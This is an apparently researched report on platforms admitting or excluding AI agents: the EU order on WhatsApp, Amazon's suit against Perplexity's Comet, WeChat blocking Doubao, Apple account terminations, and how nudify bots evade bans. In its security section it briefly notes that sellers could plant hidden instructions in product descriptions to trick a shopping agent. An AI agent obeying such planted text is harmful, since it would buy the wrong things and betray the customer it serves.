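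Meta also said that people can find AI assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices, so WhatsApp isn't a key way to reach these assistants (PYMNTS's *EU Tells Meta to Allow Room for Rival AI Assistants*). This is a good argument about a product as well known as ChatGPT, but a weaker one about a product from a small company like Poke's developer, which can't count on people to seek out its website.

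According to the Commission, rivals don't have to prove that they need WhatsApp. Under the 1998 *Bronner* ruling, a dominant company usually has to share its infrastructure only if competitors can't do without it. In its February 2025 *Android Auto* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice dropped that condition for infrastructure that a company had developed for others to use. Schrepel found that the WhatsApp decision was the first in which the Commission relied on this exception. The Commission reasoned that Meta had built the interface for outside businesses and kept it open to them for more than three years.

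Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reported Meta's complaint that the order let some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. Ribera replied that the Commission was only asking Meta to resume what it had been doing by choice. The Commission also rejected the argument that forced sharing discourages investment, because Meta had already decided to invest in an open interface.

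Meta has a better case on cost than on technical load, because carrying messages costs money and OpenAI can afford to pay. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order of this kind that set the price at zero, and he notes that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. A fee based on Meta's actual costs and charged to all businesses that send similar numbers of messages would be much easier to defend than one charged only to general-purpose assistants.

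The reasoning could also discourage hosts from offering free access. If a dominant messaging service can't easily withdraw that access, its lawyers may advise it never to offer any, or to offer only a short trial. Smaller services have less reason to worry, because the rule applies only to dominant companies.

### The appeal, Italy and Brazil

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), and appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend such an order, but the court can suspend it. The law firm Steptoe cites a 2001 precedent in which the court suspended interim measures against IMS Health within a few months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

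The Commission will need stronger evidence in its main case against Meta, which is still open. So far it has found only that Meta seems "at first sight" to have broken the law. Steptoe expects the outcome to depend on whether rival assistants truly need WhatsApp. That test is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reliance on *Android Auto*, so the courts may have to decide how far the exception in that case extends.

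Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the case to cover the ban and imposed its own interim measures, according to escadas in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. For this reason, the Commission at first left Italy out of its investigation. Meta says a court in Brazil dismissed the same issue, PYMNTS reports.

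### Agents that arrive without an invitation

The assistants on WhatsApp used an interface that Meta had built for outside software. Other agents use a website or app as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking, so they don't need the platform to list them or give them an account.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent of this kind. Users can ask it to find and buy a product on Amazon through their own accounts. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, which banned use of the agent inside Amazon accounts while the case continued.

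Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could shut out another company's service even if users had willingly given that service their passwords. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the service broke the hacking law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the court thought Comet worked:

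1. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads pages from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. When the user gives the agent a task, it takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions about where to go next.
4. The agent carries out the instructions in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The hacking law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission, and the judges reasoned that this has to be a person. They regarded the agent as a tool and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. They also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

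Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling on Perplexity's agent, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws on the facts before it, which included where the software ran. If an agent ran on its developer's servers and logged in to Amazon from there, the developer would look much more like the one accessing Amazon's computers. Two agents could therefore do the same shopping for the same customer and have different legal positions.

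Rijo notes that Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. It could presumably also try to detect and block them, or close the accounts of customers who use them. Closing accounts would be hard on customers, who may not know that the terms forbid an agent that came with their browser. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also have broken Amazon's rules.

A similar dispute began in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could operate other companies' apps, for example to compare prices in several shops. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it, and Alibaba's shopping and payment apps also interfered with the assistant. Tencent, which owns WeChat, attributed the problem to existing security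 checks. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and soon limited what it could do in financial apps and some games.

An app can refuse to work when it detects automated control, regardless of who a court says is accessing it. ByteDance therefore could not solve this by running its software on the user's device, as Perplexity did.

### Self-interest and security

Large platforms have several commercial reasons to resist agents. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, much of it for products in its search results. A person shopping for a kettle sees those advertisements, but an agent told to find the cheapest kettle with good reviews can ignore them. An agent can also check other shops with no extra effort from the customer, which makes it harder for Amazon to rely on customers returning out of habit.

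The platform also risks losing its direct relationship with its customers. If people always ask Doubao to order dinner or book a taxi, ByteDance learns what they want and can influence which company gets the order. Tencent and Alibaba have their own AI assistants and would prefer to be in that position. Meta could expect more people to use Meta AI if it were the only general assistant in WhatsApp.

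Hosts also have incentives to admit agents. Amazon still makes a sale when an agent buys a kettle, and a shop that blocks agents may lose the order to one that admits them. Small shops have little advertising income to protect, so they may welcome the extra customers. A platform has the strongest incentive to exclude agents when people will keep using it anyway.

The security and privacy reasons can be genuine too. Comet's agent sends screenshots to Perplexity, and a screenshot of an Amazon account may show a home address or past purchases. In WeChat, the screen also shows messages from other people, who haven't agreed to share them with ByteDance. A dishonest seller could trick an agent into buying the wrong thing by hiding instructions in a product description. A platform that detects fraud by watching for automated clicks may be unable to tell a customer's agent from a thief's program.

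A platform can have both kinds of reasons at once, so asking about its motives may not settle much. Three questions about the restriction itself are easier to answer:

1. Is it narrow? A platform worried about payments could require the customer to confirm each purchase and let agents do the rest.
2. Is there evidence for it? The platform should be able to point to incidents, test results or measured costs.
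3. Does the host's own agent have to meet the same standard? If screenshots of private messages are too sensitive for an outside company's servers, the host should explain how its own assistant handles the same messages.

A ban on nudify apps is easy to justify because it covers one harmful function, outside testers have demonstrated the harm many times, and neither Apple nor Google offers such an app. WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose assistants is hard to justify. It applied to all of them regardless of size, the Commission found Meta's technical justification unconvincing, and Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on the platform.

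Amazon's position is less clear. Its lawsuit concerned only one product, but it wanted that product kept out of customers' accounts altogether, even for simple searches. Its safety concerns could be well founded, and the appeals court decided the case without needing to settle them. Amazon also offers its own shopping assistant. It could strengthen its case by publishing security requirements for agents, applying them to its own assistant and admitting any competitor that met them.

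WeChat's checks are hard to judge from outside. They predate ByteDance's assistant, and if they stop all automated control, they at least treat outside companies equally. But logging people out of their main messaging app is a blunt response to an assistant they chose to use.

Holding a host's own agent and outside agents to the same standards needn't produce the same results. A host can inspect its own agent's code, fix it within hours and answer for its mistakes, but it may know nothing about an outside agent except that it clicks very quickly. A host may therefore reasonably ask outsiders for more proof, as long as it tells them what proof would be enough. If no proof would be enough, the host is more likely to be shutting them out for commercial reasons.

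### Apple's account terminations

A host can also shut out honest developers when it has nothing to gain from it. In November 2026 Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review team, accused the team of closing developers' accounts without proper evidence. Tsai (2026) quotes his allegations at length in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*.

Section 3.2(f) of Apple's agreement with developers covers dishonest conduct, and a developer whose account is closed under it loses every app they have in the store. Shoemaker describes the maker of an AI photo app who received a notice about manipulative or misleading behaviour. The notice gave examples of such behaviour, but Shoemaker says the developer had done none of them. He also says the notice didn't identify an app, a version or a date, and included no screenshot.

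According to Shoemaker, a separate fraud team handled these terminations when he worked at Apple, and used them only for serious deception such as payment fraud and fake reviews. He says App Review has been issuing them since about mid-2026, with no apparent oversight. A reviewer tired of a developer's tenth resubmission may then help decide whether that developer is dishonest. Shoemaker thinks Apple is in effect expelling some people "for making it work too hard".

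These are one former manager's allegations. Shoemaker knows how the process used to work, but he has to infer how it works now from letters and developers' accounts. Developers who have lost their income have good reason to leave out awkward facts, and Apple may have evidence it didn't include in the letter.

Apple says it closes accounts for fraud and abuse, and that its rules protect honest developers as well as users. In its October notice on nudify apps, Apple said it wants "great apps and the innovative developers behind them to succeed". The notice explains the rules against hidden features but doesn't address individual terminations.

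Apple does face deceptive apps. In the network of disguised deepfake apps that WIRED described, each newly installed app sent a server details such as the user's location and language. The server then selected either the harmless version or the explicit one. A researcher who took the software apart found that one apparent trigger was the user having arrived through an ad on Meta's platforms.

But honest developers also let a server decide what an app shows. They may turn on a feature in one country first, or show two designs to different people to see which works better. An AI app can also change when its model provider releases an update, even if the developer has changed nothing. A reviewer who sees an approved app behave differently should investigate, but the difference alone doesn't prove bait-and-switch.

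Even a low error rate would affect many developers. If Apple was wrong about 1% of the 193,000 developer accounts it terminated in 2025, it removed more than 1,900 by mistake. The true rate could be higher or lower, and the total doesn't show how many accounts Apple later restored.

### What notice, reasons and appeal would add

Advance notice would let a developer correct a misunderstanding before losing their business. A developer whose photo app starts producing nudes after a model update could switch off the feature that day. Notice is a bad idea when delay would be dangerous, as with an app that steals passwords. In those cases, Apple could block new downloads immediately and decide later whether to close the account.

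Specific reasons would let a developer answer a host's accusation. A developer can check a claim like "Version 3.2 showed explicit templates to users in Germany on 4 October" against their own records, but "You misled reviewers" is almost impossible to disprove. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give specific reasons and a way to complain.

Explaining a rejection can also help dishonest developers by showing them what gave them away. Shoemaker says he kept Apple's guidelines vague on purpose, so that bad actors couldn't argue their way around them. He thinks this works only if reviewers then tell the developer what they saw. Apple could do that without revealing how it found the problem, for instance by showing a screenshot of the explicit template without mentioning the test account that found it.

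An appeal is most useful if someone new decides it. If Shoemaker is right about the current process, sending appeals back to App Review would require reviewers to admit their own mistakes. The fraud team would be a better choice, since its members didn't reject the app and are used to weighing evidence. Apple could also publish how many terminations developers appealed and how many it reversed. A high reversal rate would suggest that reviewers were closing accounts too readily, although a low one might only mean that the appeals process was poor.

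Appeals also need to be quick. A small developer may not survive three months without sales, even if Apple then apologises and restores the account. So checking the evidence before closing an account protects developers better than a generous appeal afterwards, at least when the suspected violation isn't putting anyone in danger.

These procedures would have done little for the assistants on WhatsApp. Meta gave existing providers three months' notice and explained its reasons publicly, and any internal appeal would have gone to Meta, which had a competing product. The providers needed a regulator that could overrule Meta. Even though the regulator acted unusually fast, they waited almost five months from the start of the full ban for an order restoring free access.

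## Does removing an agent from one platform reduce harm?

When a host removes a harmful agent, the agent's developer and users are usually still online. The service may close for good, return to the same host under a new name, or move to another host. If it returns or moves, it may lose users because some people never find the new version.

| Outcome | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The service ends | Its websites, payment accounts and related bots also stop, and stay inactive for months |
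| It returns under a new name | A new listing shares the old one's developer, payment account, code or menus |
| It moves to another host | Old links lead to the new host, and use there rises |
| It loses users on the way | Fewer people use all the versions together than used the original |

A count of removals doesn't show whether operators gave up or relaunched their bots after a ban. If an operator relaunches a banned bot ten times and the host bans it each time, the host records 11 removals, compared with one if the operator gives up after the first ban. A host can therefore record more removals when its bans are less effective.

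Counting users is better but can also mislead. Suppose 2,000 of a nudify bot's 10,000 users make eight images a month each, and the other 8,000 make one every two months. If a ban drives away 6,000 of the occasional users, the bot loses 60% of its users but produces only 15% fewer images. Researchers would need data from both the old host and the new one to measure the change in images, and hosts rarely publish that data.

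### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was a website where people shared sexual deepfakes and learned how to make them. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a similar community. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and on 5 May MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied the two events together because they came a week apart. They collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two pornography sites, which they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

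They used a method called *synthetic control*. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that the combination closely matched the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. They used this combination to estimate what would have happened without the two events. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections to check whether the deepfake section's difference from its estimate was unusually large.

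| Section | Posts per week above or below the estimate, averaged over 23 weeks | Typical posts per week | How unusual the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 10,000 | 1st of 10 sections |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1,500 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 900 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 200 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 500 | 8th of 48 |

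Site A also gained 111 more new or returning contributors a week than expected. Of 1,000 posts that started discussions in 4chan's requests section, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. The people in the pictures were often girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

The study gives good evidence that the law and the shutdown together did not cause a general fall in posting, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved to these sites, because it didn't follow individual users. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week if they were evenly spread. Site A's increase alone was more than five times that, so former MrDeepfakes users probably can't account for most of it.

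Some of the increase may have happened anyway. AI image tools were improving quickly, and the sections used for comparison contained mostly ordinary pornography, which better tools wouldn't have increased. Activity on site A began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also recovering from an 11-day outage in April. Deepfake posting might have grown even faster if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

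The study also ended before May 2026, when platforms first had to remove reported images within 48 hours. It therefore tested how people reacted to a new criminal law and the loss of one large site, not how well the removal rules work.

Traffic to the sites that make the images didn't fall either. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that ten leading nudify websites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

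Civitai's ban on models of real people, also in May 2025, provides clearer evidence that removed models move to other platforms. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 such models on Civitai before the ban and cites a report that about 5,000 later moved to Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, about 15% reappeared there. Some of the others may have become harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could still use and share them.

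In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied a different part of 4chan between June and November 2025. Mentions of models and related tools rose briefly in July and August, and the researchers think Civitai's ban could have caused the rise. But their data begin after the ban, so they can't compare these mentions with the level before it.

Their study does suggest that losing an easy tool matters to people without technical skills. Experts can train a replacement model themselves, but people who depend on strangers to make an image for them will often get nothing. By their count, only 0.4% of 17,702 such requests succeeded.

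### How Telegram bots survive a ban

In the Centre for Information Resilience's August 2026 investigation, Jarvis found that the parts of the nudify business that are hardest to rebuild are often outside Telegram, which helps explain why banning one bot may achieve little.

The bots reward users for inviting friends, which helps operators rebuild an audience after a ban. Some users posted invitation links to several bots at once. Bots also directed people to a permanent website or a pinned message, which could link to a replacement bot. An operator who kept customers' credit balances on a separate server could restore them in the new bot, giving paying customers a reason to return.

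Some bots accepted Stars, while others advertised cryptocurrency or external payment pages, which would still work after a Telegram ban. Several bots had the same menus, prices and error messages, so they may have bought images from the same supplier. If so, the supplier could still serve the rest after one was banned.

Brands that seem separate may also belong to the same group. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked four popular nudify services, including ClothOff and Undress, to one loosely connected network. A ban on one brand could send its customers to another run by the same people.

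Jarvis's investigation shows how operators prepare for bans but doesn't measure how many customers follow a banned operator. Many of the older links no longer worked, which could mean that those services had closed or that their operators had replaced the links.

Medeiros and colleagues found a small example on Reddit of users moving to another service. Someone complained that a nudify bot on Telegram had disappeared along with their unused credits, and another user replied with a referral link to an alternative. The study also suggests that rewards affect how often users mention an app. Mentions of one leading nudify app fell sharply after October 2025, when it gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Most of the later mentions were complaints about lost credits, though some users moved to other apps.

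### Other kinds of agents

People who use nudify bots usually know what they want and may look for it elsewhere after a ban. Victims of a malicious skill that steals passwords have no reason to follow its publisher after a registry removes it, and the removal may protect people who would have installed it later. But the publisher can upload a copy under another name, so the registry has to recognise the code or the person behind it.

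Companion chatbots are more like nudify bots in this respect, because users may be strongly attached to them. The companion app SpicyChat left Apple's store and later stopped working even for people who had installed it on their iPhones, but they could still use the website (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Disrupted Companionship*). So if a store removes a companion because it is unsafe for children, a child may keep talking to it in a browser, outside the store's parental controls.

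A complete shutdown doesn't always end the relationship either. When Soulmate, another companion service, closed, a study of 58 users found that most experienced it as a serious loss and many tried to recreate their companion on another service (cited in Do et al.).

Removing an AI companion can also cause harm. Do and colleagues collected 30 cases in which companies closed or changed a companion service, and analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. The effects were generally larger when people lost features that had sustained the relationship.

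These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Except where users lost their companion completely, the researchers included only cases with evidence that users had reacted badly. They also measured only what people wrote in the two weeks afterwards, not their mental health. Even so, a host that has to remove a popular companion could give users notice and information about support, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

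### Comparing places to intervene

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find, share or sell sexual deepfakes. Six of them are most relevant to a harmful service that moves between hosts.

| Place to intervene | What the company can see | Who would have to cooperate | How operators could get around it |
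|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | The app, its developer's account and store payments | Apple and Google for most phones | Use a website or messaging bot |
| Advertising | The advertisement, the advertiser and the linked page | Meta and other advertising companies | Reword the advertisement or pay users to recruit others |
| Search | What people search for and which sites appear | A few large search companies | Rely on regular visitors and links posted elsewhere |
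| Payments | The seller's account, the amount and sometimes the product | Card networks, payment firms and cryptocurrency services | Use another seller's account or cryptocurrency |
| Web hosting | The customer's account, the domain and some technical traffic | Many companies, though a few serve a large share of sites | Move the site to another company or country |
| Model providers | Requests and images, if they run the model | One company for each closed model | Use another provider or run an open model |

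App stores can noticeably change what people find. In March 2026, investigators for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) easily found nudify apps in both major stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Competing tools were still available on the web, where the investigators found 181 nudify websites with a combined total of more than 40 million visitors a month. The Tech Transparency Project also found many nudify apps in October by using other search terms.

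According to the institute's traffic figures, the ten most popular sites got 25% of their visits from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertisements. Just over half of visits were direct, many presumably from people who already knew the address. Better search filtering could therefore keep out many newcomers but would affect regular customers much less.

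Advertising's 2.7% share may understate its importance, because someone can discover a site through an advertisement and then return directly many times. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 of these advertisements on Meta's services in 2025. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* found that advertisers had replaced explicit terms with vaguer ones to avoid detection. Meta could check each advertisement's destination as well as its wording.

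Cutting off payments could hurt operators even if their customers find the new address. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many sites displayed familiar card logos while sending payments through cryptocurrency services. Telegram has more control over bots that take Stars, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

Web hosting is fairly concentrated. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites, 62 of which used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. Losing a service provider was enough to shut down the MrDeepfakes website, although people continued to post deepfakes elsewhere. Losing a host can cause an operator more trouble than a bot ban, especially if the operator has no backup of the data.

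Governments can also act against the websites themselves, but they often need help from abroad. In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains that published sexual deepfakes, after a tip from Italian police, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Deepfake site taken down by DOJ DHS* (2026). In Britain, Ofcom fined the company behind a nudify site £55,000 in November 2025. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that people could no longer open the site from a British internet address. A VPN can get around such blocks, as Jarvis found with other nudify sites.

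A model provider may be able to stop several services at once, because many apps and bots can send requests to the same model. The provider can block a request before the model generates an image, whereas a search company can only make the service harder to find. But an operator who runs a copy of an open model doesn't need the provider's permission, and nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

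Payments and shared image suppliers seem the most promising places to act against organised businesses, since a bot's name is much easier to replace than a way to get paid. Advertising and search are better places to stop first-time users. Neither approach does much to stop someone who makes images on a home computer and never sells them. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study how action at one point affects the others, so this ranking is based on how the businesses work, not on a direct comparison of results.

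American lawmakers have mostly focused on individuals. Only five of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed explicitly targeted technology companies. Minnesota added another such law in May 2026, barring people who control websites, apps or other services from letting users nudify images.

### Following developers across hosts

Hosts could make relaunching harder by recognising a banned developer or agent that appears elsewhere. OpenAI already checks the identities of plugin developers, Discord checks those of developers whose bots are widely installed, and EU law requires similar checks on traders. These checks mainly help the host that makes them. China's planned system of agent identities would be broader, but it isn't yet a legal requirement.

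Researchers have proposed giving agents their own identifiers. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would extend a common standard for logging in to websites so that an agent's login token identifies the organisation that provides the agent, the model it uses and the particular copy, or *instance*, that is running. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry in which every agent has a permanent random identifier.

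Identifying individual instances matters because thousands of agents can use the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a fingerprint of the model can't tell them apart. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each instance its own identifier, linked to the people responsible for it, and keeping records of what the instance does.

Linking an agent's identifier to a person or company is essential for enforcing bans. Suppose Telegram bans a companion bot and tells other hosts its identifier. The warning is almost useless if the developer can re-register the same software under a new identifier in seconds. But if both identifiers lead to the same verified company, another host has a reason to look more closely.

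*AI Identity* (2026) notes that a credential can verify what an agent is but not what it will do, since the same model can give different answers to the same request. Someone can also copy a model and run many instances, and it is hard to prove that an identity belongs to only one of them unless the identity is linked to particular hardware.

A shared list of banned developers would be simpler, but there doesn't appear to be one that covers the main hosts of AI agents. The closest working examples are narrower. ClawHub and Hugging Face both use VirusTotal, but its data identify malicious files, not developers. Apple's October rule on trafficking and child exploitation apps creates a ban across several stores, but it depends on Apple's control of the iPhone.

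Jarvis recommends sharing more than a bot's name. A report could connect the bot to its backup website, referral posts and payment details, so investigators would treat a relaunch as part of an existing case. This would be more useful than a list of usernames, which operators can change in minutes.

Incident reports could alert hosts to harmful agents before their own users are harmed. The AI Incident Database already collects public reports of AI failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a more specialised database that gives each case a permanent number and classifies how the agent failed. But the cause of an incident is often unclear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that it might be the person who started the task, a malicious tool, bad data or a fault in how agents communicate. A host that bans the agent named in a report could therefore punish the wrong developer.

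Mistakes would be more serious on a shared list. If Apple wrongly closes a developer's account, the developer may still be able to sell an Android app. If Google, OpenAI and Telegram automatically copied Apple's decision, the developer could lose all four outlets because of one reviewer's mistake. Several hosts might then appear to agree when only one had examined the evidence.

Identity checks also carry privacy risks. A volunteer who runs a bot for refugees may have good reason not to give a messaging company their passport, and a leak could expose developers to governments they criticise. If someone's personal agent used the same permanent identifier to book a hotel, order medicine and contact a lawyer, those businesses could combine their records about the person. A separate identifier for each service would give more privacy but make a banned agent harder to track across services.

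A shared list would also give large hosts more power over their competitors. Meta barred rival assistants from WhatsApp for reasons unrelated to safety. If other hosts had to honour such a ban, Meta could exclude a rival from services it didn't own.

Hosts could reduce these risks by limiting the list to serious, well-documented abuse, such as password theft or making sexual images of real people without their consent. They could share the evidence, tell the developer about the entry and remove it after a successful appeal. Each host would then decide for itself whether to ban the agent. This would be slower than an automatic ban, so a host that received a credible warning could suspend new installations while it checked.
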